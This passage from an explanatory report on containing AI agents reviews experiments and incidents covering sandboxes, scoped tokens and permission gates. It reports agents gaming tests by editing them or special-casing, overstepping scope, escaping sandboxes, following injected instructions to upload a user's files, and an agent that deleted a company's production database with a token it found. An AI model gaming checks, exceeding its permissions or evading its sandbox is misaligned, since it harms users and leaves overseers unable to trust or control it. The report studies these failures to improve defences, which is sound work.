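The prompts told the agents not to modify the tests, but the looser prompts didn't mention the other shortcuts. The results therefore reflect both how agents handle unstated constraints and whether they obey stated ones.

On the short problems with conflicting tests, the loosest prompt was an instruction to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest was an instruction to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to shape the code just to pass them. Zhong and colleagues found that the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's rate of shortcuts from 92% to 1%, and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original, solvable problems.

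An intermediate prompt dropped the request to pass all the tests and kept only the request to follow the description. This narrowed the goal in a sense, but both models still took shortcuts more than 85% of the time. Telling the agent what to do about a flawed test did help. Strict wording helped less on the larger repair tasks, where it lowered the shortcut rate from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

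The researchers then varied the agents' access to the tests on the repair tasks. By default, agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful shortcuts to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks, where the tests were correct. Read-only access restored that performance and made edits to the tests useless, because the researchers undid any edits before scoring. The result therefore concerns successful shortcuts rather than attempts.

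The benefit of read-only access depends on which shortcuts a model uses. On the conflicting repair tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their classified shortcuts, and read-only access worked particularly well for Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds of shortcut more than 14% of the time, so edits to the tests can account for at most 58% of their shortcuts. Protecting other files can't prevent the remaining kinds, because they are in the code that the agent is supposed to write. They violate limits on how to do the job, the type of constraint that m counts in the exposure model.

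Hiding the tests stops an agent from reading them as well as editing them, so the agent cannot write special cases for them. The exposure model counts only what an agent can change, but this result suggests that what it can read also affects how often it breaks constraints.

One of the most effective remedies in the study let agents end the run and call for a person by submitting a particular phrase. Zhong and colleagues told them to do this if they found a mistake in the task. The remedy reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting repair tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although it did much less for Opus 4.1. The agents received both the option and an instruction to use it, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. But it supports the earlier point that the average harm depends on what a stuck agent can do instead.

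Agents with more elaborate tools also took more shortcuts on the repair tasks. This is weak evidence for the action-space view, because even the simpler setup let the agent run shell commands, so the additional text editor and Python tool gave it little new authority. The researchers suspect that the models had mostly trained with such tools and were more inclined to cheat in a familiar setup.

These models date from 2025. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave impossible tasks to newer models, and the wording of the instructions still affected what they did. By default, Anthropic's Fable referred the problem to a person and then stopped, but it shifted toward stopping directly if the instructions said to stop when tests were flawed. The paper also gave agents a wider set of tools under the same instructions. This had the largest effect on OpenAI's Sol in cases where it already treated a forged authorization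 as a real conflict over authority. The tools seemed to affect whether the model acted on its reading of the situation.

### Experiments that cross related factors

No published experiment appears to have varied goal breadth and action space independently, but a few have combined related factors.

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of requests and the number of tools. Its agents could look up private data in eight areas, including banking and health care, and overstepped by retrieving more than the request required. Each request had a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all requiring the same minimal set of tools. Across seven models, precise requests led to almost no unnecessary tool calls, while vague ones led to 2.7 times as many calls as necessary.

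Part of that effect comes from the scoring. The benchmark allows only a lookup of the checking balance for "Give me an update on my finances", but a user who says that may well want more. Human judges considered 93.3% of the extra lookups unwanted after precise requests and 63.9% after vague ones.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues kept the requests fixed and raised the number of tools from four to 48. The number of calls rose to about twice the number necessary with 24 tools, then leveled off. Most of the added tools came from unrelated areas, such as travel tools for a banking request. When the researchers instead added tools from the same area and used only moderate and vague requests, two models made 3.6 times as many calls as necessary with ten tools and about 4.2 times with 15 or 20. The agents mostly misused tools closely related to the task, so removing unrelated tools may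 prevent few violations.

A prompt that listed exactly the necessary tools nearly eliminated excess tool use. When the list included extra tools, the agents used more of them, roughly in proportion to how many it allowed. The study does not report whether the number of tools matters more for vague requests than for precise ones. Its vague and precise requests also differ in clarity rather than breadth.

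Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, came closer to a full crossing. In simulated office and software tasks, they varied whether a forbidden action was possible and whether the agent could still see the rule against it. Long-running agents often work from a summary of their earlier history, and here some of the summaries left out the rule. Five models produced these violation rates across 1,200 runs:

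| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rule visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rule missing | 0% | 55.0% |

The zero violation rates after the action was removed are nearly true by definition, because the simulation offered no other way to break the rule. The drop in violations from 55.0% to 9.3% when the rule was visible is more informative. In ten further kinds of task, restoring the rule reduced violations from 62% to zero, even though the action remained possible. Written rules therefore worked almost as well as removing the action, but someone had to think of each rule in advance.

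Ying and colleagues also varied the urgency of the task, and greater urgency raised the overall rate only from 14.5% to 17.7%. Urgency is different from breadth, since an urgent request can still be narrow, such as one to restart a single server.

A tool can also be available without leading to violations. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents worked alongside others and could take an action that belonged to another agent. The tool for this action was always available, but none of the three models took the action in any of the 624 runs where the prompt did not list it among the options. All the violations came from runs where the prompt listed it. The tool added a constraint that agents could violate, but the probability of violating it (p) was very low unless the prompt also presented the action as an option.

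Two other studies vary what agents can do but not how broad their goals are. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives models the same prompts with and without working tools, but only for transferring funds. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) runs the same 89 programming tasks under three levels of enforced permissions and measures success and cost. Its setup could be used to compare restricting permissions with narrowing goals if it also included broader and narrower goals and counted out-of-scope actions.

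The main comparisons so far are:

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | How uniquely the request identifies the object | Task, tools and files | Safe success among runs that acted fell from 67.9% to 8.6% |
| Ji and colleagues | Bounded objects or shared controls | Patterns of wording, but not the tasks | Agents exceeded scope in 14–38% of runs on bounded objects, and in 60% and 77% on shared controls |
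| Qu and colleagues | Consent text | Task, tools and framework | Removing it added 11.9–17.2 points in 76 chosen pairs |
| Qu and colleagues | Framework | Scenarios and models | 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands, 5.4–27.7% in the others |
| Zhong and colleagues | Strictness of the prompt | Tasks and tools | GPT-5's shortcuts fell from 92% to 1% on short problems and from 66% to 54% on repairs |
| Zhong and colleagues | Access to the tests | Repair tasks | Hiding tests nearly ended shortcuts but hurt performance; read-only access stopped only edits to tests |
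| Zhang and colleagues | Number of tools | Requests | Excess calls rose up to 24 tools, then leveled off |
| Ying and colleagues | Whether the forbidden action was possible, and whether the rule was visible | Task | 0% if impossible; otherwise 9.3% with the rule and 55.0% without |

### An experiment that would separate the two views

The simplest version of the missing experiment combines two goals with two sets of tools, giving four conditions. The broad goal could be the project handover from the earlier example, which covers 100 things, and the narrow goal could be to update five of the same documents. Both requests should name exactly what they cover, so that the narrow one isn't also clearer.

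One set of tools would let the agent change only the 100 things that the handover requires, and the other would include a shell that lets it change 145. A sandbox should enforce the difference, because describing the tools in the prompt might also change which actions the agent considers. The model, the framework and the files would stay the same in all four conditions.

The researchers would then need to count the constraints. They could write one list of possible outcomes, including different ways of changing the documents, and ask a panel of users which ones would be unacceptable for each goal. A single list would keep the counts comparable. A sandbox test could establish which outcomes the agent can bring about with each set of tools. If there are two unstated limits on how to change each thing (m = 2), the formula r + (m − 1)i predicts these counts:

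| | Only the necessary tools (r = 100) | Shell (r = 145) |
|---|---|---|
| Update five documents (i = 5) | 105 | 150 |
| Hand over the project (i = 100) | 200 | 245 |

As in the earlier example, the broader goal would then add more constraints than the shell, which would favor the goal-breadth view. If m were 1, both goals would have 100 constraints with the necessary tools and 145 with the shell, as the action-space view predicts. The experiment would therefore measure m, since the difference between the rows divided by 95 is m − 1. The result would hold only for similar jobs and tools. A shell that could change 10,000 things would add more constraints than the broader goal even if m were 2, so the researchers should repeat the test with several pairs of goals and sets of tools.

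Agents would also have to attempt the tasks in all four conditions, because counting constraints would not show which remedy prevents more harm. The researchers should record how serious each violation is and how much of the work the agent completes. They should compare one run of the handover with the 20 narrow runs needed to cover the same 100 things. They would need about 435 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 10% and 5%. That is slightly fewer than the 500 scenarios that Qu and colleagues used for most combinations of model and framework.

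## Sandboxing

A sandbox removes actions while leaving the tools in place. The folder agent can keep its shell and run any program on the machine, but the operating system limits what those programs can access. This avoids the problem with OpenCode's planning mode, where the agent could still use the shell to bring about any outcome.

### One command inside a sandbox

Suppose the folder agent writes a short clean-up script and runs it from the shell. The script deletes a scratch file in the folder, deletes an old copy of the project in a neighboring backup folder, and sends a list of file names to a website that identifies unknown files. The user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox. Going by Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the command then runs as follows:

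1. Before the script starts, Claude Code draws up the paths the command may read, the paths it may write to and the network addresses it may contact. It starts the command under those limits, using a tool called Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux. Every program that the script starts inherits the same limits.
2. The script tries to delete the scratch file. A program can't change the disk by itself and has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system. The folder is writable, so the kernel deletes the file.
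3. The script tries to delete the old copy in the backup folder, which it may read but not change. The kernel refuses and returns an error, such as "Operation not permitted" or "Read-only file system".
4. The script tries to contact the website. It has no direct route to the network, only a connection to a proxy, which is a relay program running outside the sandbox. The proxy doesn't find the website on the list of allowed addresses, so it either waits for the user to decide or refuses.
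5. The errors go back to the agent as the command's output. The agent can give up, try something else or ask to run the command again outside the sandbox.

The kernel checks each operation as it happens, so it doesn't matter what the command looks like. A reviewer who saw only the script's name would have to guess what it does. The sandbox stops the deletion in step 3 even if the deletion is performed by a program that the script downloaded last week. But the kernel doesn't check the purpose of an operation, so in step 2 it would have deleted the credentials file just as it would the scratch file.

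### What the agent shares with the host

Operating-system restrictions of this kind are the lightest form of isolation. A container gives the agent's programs their own files and installed software but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and small versions called microVMs leave out most of the simulated hardware so they start quickly.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Separate from the host |
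|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel, installed programs, all files the rules allow | Little besides a temporary folder |
| Container | Kernel, any folders the deployer connects | Other files, installed programs |
| Virtual machine | Physical hardware, any folders the deployer connects | Kernel, other files, installed programs |

The kernel enforces the sandbox's rules, so if the agent's programs share the host's kernel, one serious flaw in it may be enough to let them out. A program that takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* accordingly rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation.

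Anthropic uses all three forms, according to its May 2026 article *How we contain Claude across products*. Its chat service claude.ai runs code in temporary containers on the company's servers, Claude Code uses operating-system restrictions, and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, uses a virtual machine on the user's computer. The choice between the last two depends partly on the users. Most Claude Code users are developers who can judge whether to make an exception for a shell command. Many Cowork users can't, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that never requires them to make that judgment.

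The stronger boundary caused problems. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that the security software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity couldn't detect what happened inside the virtual machine.

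No form of isolation protects a folder that the agent is allowed to change. If the user connects the five-file folder to a virtual machine with full write access, the credentials file is as exposed as it was under operating-system restrictions. Cowork lets the user set each folder to read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The last setting would stop the agent from deleting the credentials file, although the agent may still be able to overwrite its contents. It would also stop the agent from deleting the trash.

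### Claude Code's defaults

These are the main defaults in Anthropic's documentation:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user or an administrator turns it on |
| What it covers | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| Writing | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
| Reading | The whole computer except a few denied folders |
| Network | No allowed addresses; a new address usually requires approval |
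| Protected files in the working folder | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files and certain Git files that can run code |
| If a command fails in the sandbox | The agent may try to run it outside |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Commands run without it |

The reading rule may be looser than a user expects. It has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so a command can read passwords in any file the user's account can read, unless someone excludes that file.

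Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover the program's own tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. Blocking shell commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. To put everything behind one boundary, the deployer has to run the whole Claude Code program inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

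By default, the user can usually approve a command's connection to a new address or let the agent rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. As with Codex's approval modes, this makes breaking the constraint less likely but not impossible. If the user has chosen the mode that skips permission prompts, both exceptions are allowed automatically. An administrator can make the boundary firm by turning off the unsandboxed retry, refusing all unlisted addresses and preventing Claude Code from starting without the sandbox.

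Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the version that runs on a user's computer starts in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits writing to the current workspace. Codex asks before going beyond those limits. It also recommends read-only access for a folder without version control, which would let a user recover a deleted file from an earlier version. For the folder agent, that recommendation could matter more than the rest of the sandbox, because the file most at risk is inside the workspace.

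### The effect on permission prompts

When sandboxed, Claude Code can run most shell commands without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

The figure measures interruptions at one company and doesn't show whether accidents fell. Accidents could also fall if people pay more attention to the remaining prompts, but some of the prompts that disappeared were about actions inside the writable folder. In the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, the shell can delete an ordinary file there without asking, even if the user's other settings would require approval for an edit. The sandbox still protects the backups in that mode, but the user no longer sees the prompt that might have saved the credentials.

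The example with 40 constraints illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the agent has a 0.5% chance of breaking each one when its user approves every command. A sandbox that limits changes to the folder and blocks the network leaves the same six constraints as removing the shell did. The overall risk still falls from 18.2%, unless the agent is more than about 6.6 times as likely to break each remaining constraint without the approval prompts. How much more likely it is depends on how carefully the user was reading them.

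### Constraints that disappear and constraints that remain

The user's expectations for the folder show where the boundary helps. The table assumes that shell commands can write only to that folder and a temporary one, that no network address is allowed, and that nobody approves an exception.

| Expectation | With the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Delete only the two trash files | Still needed |
| Keep the project files in place and under the same names | Still needed |
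| Do not open the credentials, log them or sign in with them | Still needed, except for signing in over the network |
| Leave every other folder alone | Unnecessary for changes, still needed for reading |
| Do not upload the files | Unnecessary |
| Do not publish the folder | Unnecessary |
| Do not install or schedule a clean-up program | Largely unnecessary |

A sandbox blocks any file or address that the user hasn't allowed, including ones the user has forgotten. The user therefore doesn't have to list the other projects on the laptop or guess which websites the agent might try. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The connection to the agent's model is an exception. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, so anything the agent reads is sent there even when the agent is sandboxed.

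The table partly supports the action-space view. The request is unchanged, but about half of the expectations no longer need to be stated. The rest concern the files the agent was asked to work on, which are inside the sandbox. A broader job, such as the project handover, would put more files there.

Allowing even one network address leaves more constraints unenforced than it may seem to. Anthropic reports a case in which Cowork could contact Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list of allowed addresses. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to reject keys from outside the session,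 and it now considers allowing an address to mean granting access to every function available there.

In the terms used earlier, the list controlled permission, while the agent's authority included everything the service would do on request. GitHub is a more familiar example. It may be on the list so that the agent can download a library, but the same site can also publish files, and the address list doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

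### Why files and network need separate limits

A command can get around a sandbox that limits only file access or only network access. For example, if the sandbox restricts which files the command can change but leaves the network open, the command can still read a password file elsewhere on the computer and send it to any address.

If a sandbox restricts the network but lets commands write anywhere, a command can add a line to a file that the computer runs automatically, such as the user's shell startup file. The next time the user opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access. With the same write access, an agent can change its own settings to give itself more permissions for the next session. This is why Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to startup and settings files, even inside the working folder.

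An internal exercise at Anthropic tested how much protection remains without either limit. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a step to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little to mark it as suspicious. Blocking either access to the credentials or connections to the address would have prevented the leak. Claude Code's default sandbox settings would have applied only the network limit, because they let commands read credential files.

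### When isolation fails

The main objection to relying on sandboxes is that they are programs with flaws, and a capable model may find a flaw that the sandbox's developers missed. The exposure model depends on a given set of tools reaching a fixed set of things. If a better AI model can do more with the same tools, its action space grows without anyone granting it new permissions. The argument that removing actions never makes the worst case worse is then little reassurance, because the model can still take actions that were supposed to have been removed.

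The objection now has real examples. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The Claude models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), so we can't use the incidents to estimate how often an agent doing office work would leave its sandbox.

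Agents can treat a boundary as an obstacle outside hacking exercises too. Anthropic writes that it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. It expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes but to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to close. The hypervisors and kernel filters in its products held up, while a proxy it had built itself let data out, which suggests using established components where possible.

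A defender of sandboxing can reply that most unwanted actions don't involve searching for flaws in the sandbox. An agent that mistakes a backup folder outside the sandbox for trash will run an ordinary delete command, get an error and, in most cases, stop or ask. To guard against such mistakes, users need to state almost none of the constraints on what lies outside the sandbox, even if the isolation is imperfect.

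Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three mistakes made by agents at the company. The agents deleted branches from a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. All three actions required a network connection. If the agents were using shell commands, a shell sandbox that allowed no network addresses would have blocked these actions or at least forced a request for approval. Even if the sandbox had allowed the database's address, it would probably have blocked the database change, because most database programs don't use the sandbox's proxy and so can't connect.

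But people give agents network access because the agents' work requires it. A developer whose agent has to update a database will probably let that command run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Branch deletion is even harder for a sandbox to prevent. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its records, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on the user's own computer, and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. If the agent's job includes uploading code to that server, the sandbox has to allow the server's address. Requests to delete branches go to the same address, so the sandbox lets them through too, and whether they succeed depends on the agent's credential.

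## Scoped credentials

When an agent asks GitHub to delete a branch, GitHub checks the credential sent with the request, which is usually a string of characters called a token. The check happens on GitHub's servers, so it works the same way whichever command the agent ran and whether or not the agent was running in a sandbox. Most tokens work for anyone who has a copy.

### How a token carries permission

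OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing tokens, divides the work between two servers. The authorization server asks the user for consent and issues the token. The resource server holds the user's data or carries out the operations. It checks the token with each request and refuses if the token has expired or doesn't cover the operation or the object, such as a particular file or account.

In basic OAuth, an app asks for permissions using short labels called scopes, such as one for reading a user's profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) describes such labels as too coarse for a request to pay 45 euros to one merchant. It defines an extension that lets an app list the actions, account, amount and payee. If the user agrees, the bank can issue a token for that payment and reject any other use of the token.

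An app can easily request too much access by accident, because every action in an entry applies to every kind of data in that entry. An app that lists reading and writing alongside contacts and photos gets all four combinations. If it only needs to read contacts and write to photos, it has to request these in two separate entries.

### A token for one task

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a bug in one code repository. The company can register the agent's software as an app with GitHub, which then issues tokens to the app. Going by GitHub's documentation, a grant for this task could run as follows:

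1. An administrator installs the app on the company's repositories and approves a set of permissions, such as reading and changing code and issues. The app's tokens can never exceed them.
2. A user assigns the bug to the agent. The software around the model asks GitHub for a token that covers one repository and allows only reading and changing code.
3. GitHub returns the token, along with its permissions and its expiry time, which is one hour later.
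4. The software attaches the token to each of the agent's requests. If the agent tries to change another repository, GitHub refuses.
5. When the agent finishes, the software revokes the token. If it forgets to, the token stops working at the end of the hour.

If the software doesn't list permissions in its step 2 request, the token gets every permission the administrator approved for the app. This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, because the developer has to do extra work to get a narrower token.

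Revocation can also take time. When a user of Railway, a company that hosts apps and databases, withdraws an app's access, the app can't get new tokens, but the ones it already has may keep working for up to an hour.

An agent that hands part of its job to a helper agent could give it a token with fewer permissions than the user approved. An app can request such a token from an OAuth server. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a user has allowed an app to list bank accounts, read balances and transactions, and make payments. The app then requests a token that can only list accounts. The server checks that the user's approval included this action at this location, and issues the more limited token. A helper given this token couldn't use it to make a payment.

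The standard has no general test for whether one token is narrower than another, because each service defines its own permissions. Permission to write may include permission to read on one service but not on another. Each service therefore has to define its own test.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get and use permissions. It found few documented deployments that reliably keep each action within what a person delegated, trace it to that person and let them contest it.

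### The confused deputy

A valid token doesn't show on whose behalf an agent is acting. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example of a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operating system let it write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The customer presumably couldn't write to that file, but the compiler could, and it overwrote the billing records.

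A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions for them. Hardy's compiler had one source of authority for writing its statistics and another for writing the customer's output, and it couldn't keep them separate. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Hardy's colleagues gave programs a way to state which authority they were using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, the kind of reference that Miller later studied. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and customers can't give a capability for a file they can't access.

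An agent can end up in the compiler's position. Suppose it answers public bug reports with a token that can also read the company's private code, and a stranger files a report that asks the agent to paste in a private file. The agent would be using the company's authority to carry out a stranger's request. Surapani and colleagues regard prompt injection, in which an agent reads text containing instructions for it, as a form of the same problem. A token that covers only public code would prevent the leak. If the agent needs private code for other work, its software should use a separate token for that work and never attach it to a stranger's request.

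### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and vehicle tracking. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), gives this account:

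1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes before customers use them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway.
3. It went looking for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains for its services.
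4. It sent Railway a single request with the token and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so PocketOS lost them too. The most recent backup it could still use was three months old.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but this one fits the task the agent was doing.

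PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to a post Crane made on April 27 (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026).

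The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane wrote that nobody can limit a Railway token and that each one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026) that narrower tokens existed, but that PocketOS had created one for its whole account, the broadest kind. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens hadn't made the choice clear. Either way, a token that PocketOS wanted for editing domains could delete its production database.

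The case fits the action-space view. Hardly anyone assigning a routine job in staging would think to add "and don't delete the production database". That constraint mattered only because the agent could reach a token that made the deletion possible. A narrower task would probably not have helped, because the agent had already gone beyond its assigned task. But this is a single case, known because it went so badly, and it can't show how many constraints a broader task would have added. A defender of the goal-breadth view could also point out that the trouble started with a gap in the request, since apparently nobody had told the agent what to do about a credential mismatch.

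### Which change would have prevented the loss?

The agent combined a volume's ID with a token meant for something else, and Railway accepted the combination. A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent believed, provided the agent couldn't find another token. If the agent had held one of Hardy's capabilities for the domain settings instead, it could have changed only those settings.

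But Railway doesn't seem to have offered such a token. The narrowest kind described in Railway's *Public API* covers one environment of one project, such as staging or production, and the documentation doesn't mention a way to limit a token to particular operations. A staging token would have protected the production database, but if PocketOS needed to edit its production service's domains, it would have needed a production token, which might have allowed the same deletion.

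Backups that the token couldn't access would have let PocketOS restore its own data, losing only what had changed since the last copy, though they would not have prevented the deletion or the outage. Abdelwahab writes that Railway did have backups in another location. However, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything.

A delay before deletion would have worked about as well. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but those who used its API, as the agent did, had none. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted eleven days before PocketOS's, a Railway employee explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions after the PocketOS incident, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

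An instruction to work only in staging would probably have helped the least. If the agent really thought the deletion was limited to staging, it would have thought it was following the instruction. By its own account, it had already broken a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, although that rule was written for Git. An instruction to stop at any credential problem, or never to use a token from outside the task, might have worked. Visible rules prevented most violations in the experiment by Ying and colleagues, but someone at PocketOS would have had to think of such a rule beforehand.

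The domain-only token was therefore the best single remedy in principle. Of the remedies available to PocketOS at the time, separate backups look best, and they would also have protected against deletion by a person or through another token.

### Permissions that outlive the subtask

The agent would also have failed if the token had expired once PocketOS finished editing its domains. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies the same problem within a single task, where an agent needs a permission for one step but keeps it until the end.

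His system, Portico, sits between the agent and its tools. Someone writes a contract for each task, which lists the initial permissions, the extra ones the agent may request, and the events that end them. In one task, the agent has to add a time limit to one file of a program and then carry the change over to a second file. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
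2. It asks for access to the second file. The contract allows this, so Portico issues a handle, which is a reference that works only for that file and only during that step.
3. The agent edits the second file, and the tests pass.
4. Portico cancels the handle. If the agent tries to use it again, Portico refuses.

The agent can't extend or end a permission just by writing that it has finished a step. Portico relies on events that it can detect itself or that a trusted source reports, such as a test result or a person's approval. This ties a permission to the work more closely than a time limit would. A one-hour token for a five-minute step would leave the agent with 55 minutes of access it no longer needed.

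To measure the effect of revocation alone, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same permissions at the same points but never withdrew them. Agents completed the task in all ten runs with each version. When they tried to read a file again after the step that needed it, Portico blocked them in all ten runs and the other version never did. In six more cases, the model received a planted instruction to reuse an old permission, for example to change a file or send data over the network. The forbidden action went through in all six cases without revocation and in none with it.

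These results follow almost directly from the design, since a canceled handle can't work. They show that agents keep usable permissions if nobody withdraws them, but not how often an agent would misuse one without being prompted to, so they are better evidence about the number of constraints (n) than about how often agents break them (p). With revocation, n falls again after each step instead of staying at its peak until the task ends.

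Agents also completed fewer tasks with Portico. In 185 runs on 37 tasks, they succeeded in 87% with Portico and 97% with each of the alternatives, which were full access, a fixed list of permissions and an ordinary sandbox. When Portico gave them only the initial permissions and no way to request more, they succeeded in 21%. Even when agents could request more, some runs failed because the permissions were too narrow or because the agent had no way to express the request.

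Revoking permissions during a task reduced agents' success in extra tests on real software projects. Agents succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with Portico, and in all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts withdrew a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and some models didn't request it again.

### Where scoped credentials fall short

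An agent can use any credential it finds, so giving it a narrow token doesn't help much if a broad one is on the same machine. Even if PocketOS had given Cursor a token that worked only in staging, the agent could still have used the one in the unrelated file. Crane writes that the company would never have stored that token if it had known what the token could do. A deployer can search its machines for forgotten tokens and revoke them, or run the agent where it can't read the files that hold them.

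Railway recommends that agents connect through a special server, which uses short-lived tokens and doesn't store them on the user's disk. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that can be true only of actions taken through the server. The PocketOS agent did its damage by calling Railway's API directly, and an agent that finds an old account token could do the same.

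Many services also offer only coarse scopes. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, an app can ask for viewer or member access to whatever the user selects, or for admin access to entire workspaces they select. An app that needs a single operation beyond viewing has to ask for everything a member can do. In the forum thread *API token read only access*, another Railway customer, mariocodesforfun, asks for a read-only token to use with AI agents. Deployers can choose only among the tokens a service provides, and choosing well is also difficult.

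Railway's tokens specify the object more finely than the operation, but some services do the opposite. Cloudflare's *Granular API token permissions* (2026) describes a permission that lets a token log users out but not change an organization's other settings. The permission applies to a whole account, so an agent that has to log out one former employee could use the same token to log out everyone else.

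Even a token that specifies both the operation and the object has the same drawback as giving the folder agent permission to delete files one file at a time. A service with fine enough scopes could issue a token that allows deleting only certain branches, but someone would first have to work out which branches are old.

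## Permission gating by people and by models

A permission gate postpones the decision about whether a branch is old until the agent proposes to delete it. A person or a model then compares the proposed deletion with the request and approves or refuses the deletion.

### How a gate handles one command

Suppose the folder agent proposes a shell command that deletes the credentials file. Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Going by Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it would handle the command as follows:

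1. The agent proposes the command, and Claude Code holds it back.
2. Claude Code compares the command with the user's rules. A deny rule blocks it, an allow rule usually lets it run, and an ask rule sends it to the user.
3. If no rule matches, Claude Code lets the agent read files and make most edits in the working folder without review. Deleting a file through the shell doesn't fall under this exception.
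4. The second model, called the classifier, compares the command with a list of actions to block and with what the user has asked for.
5. If the classifier approves, the command runs. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In manual mode, the user takes the classifier's place and also has to approve file edits.

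Step 4 also depends on unstated constraints. The default list of actions to block includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, which covers both the trash and the credentials. To let the agent delete the trash but not the credentials, the classifier has to infer what "clean up this folder" permits, just as the agent did.

Unlike a sandbox, a gate leaves an action possible but requires a person or model to approve it. In the exposure model, n stays at 40, and the gate multiplies p by its miss rate, the share of out-of-scope actions it approves. A gate that approves half of these actions lowers p from 0.5% to 0.25%, the same improvement as the narrower request in the earlier example.

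A gate can reach a miss rate of zero by refusing every action, so the miss rate means little without the false-block rate, which is the share of authorized actions that the gate refuses.

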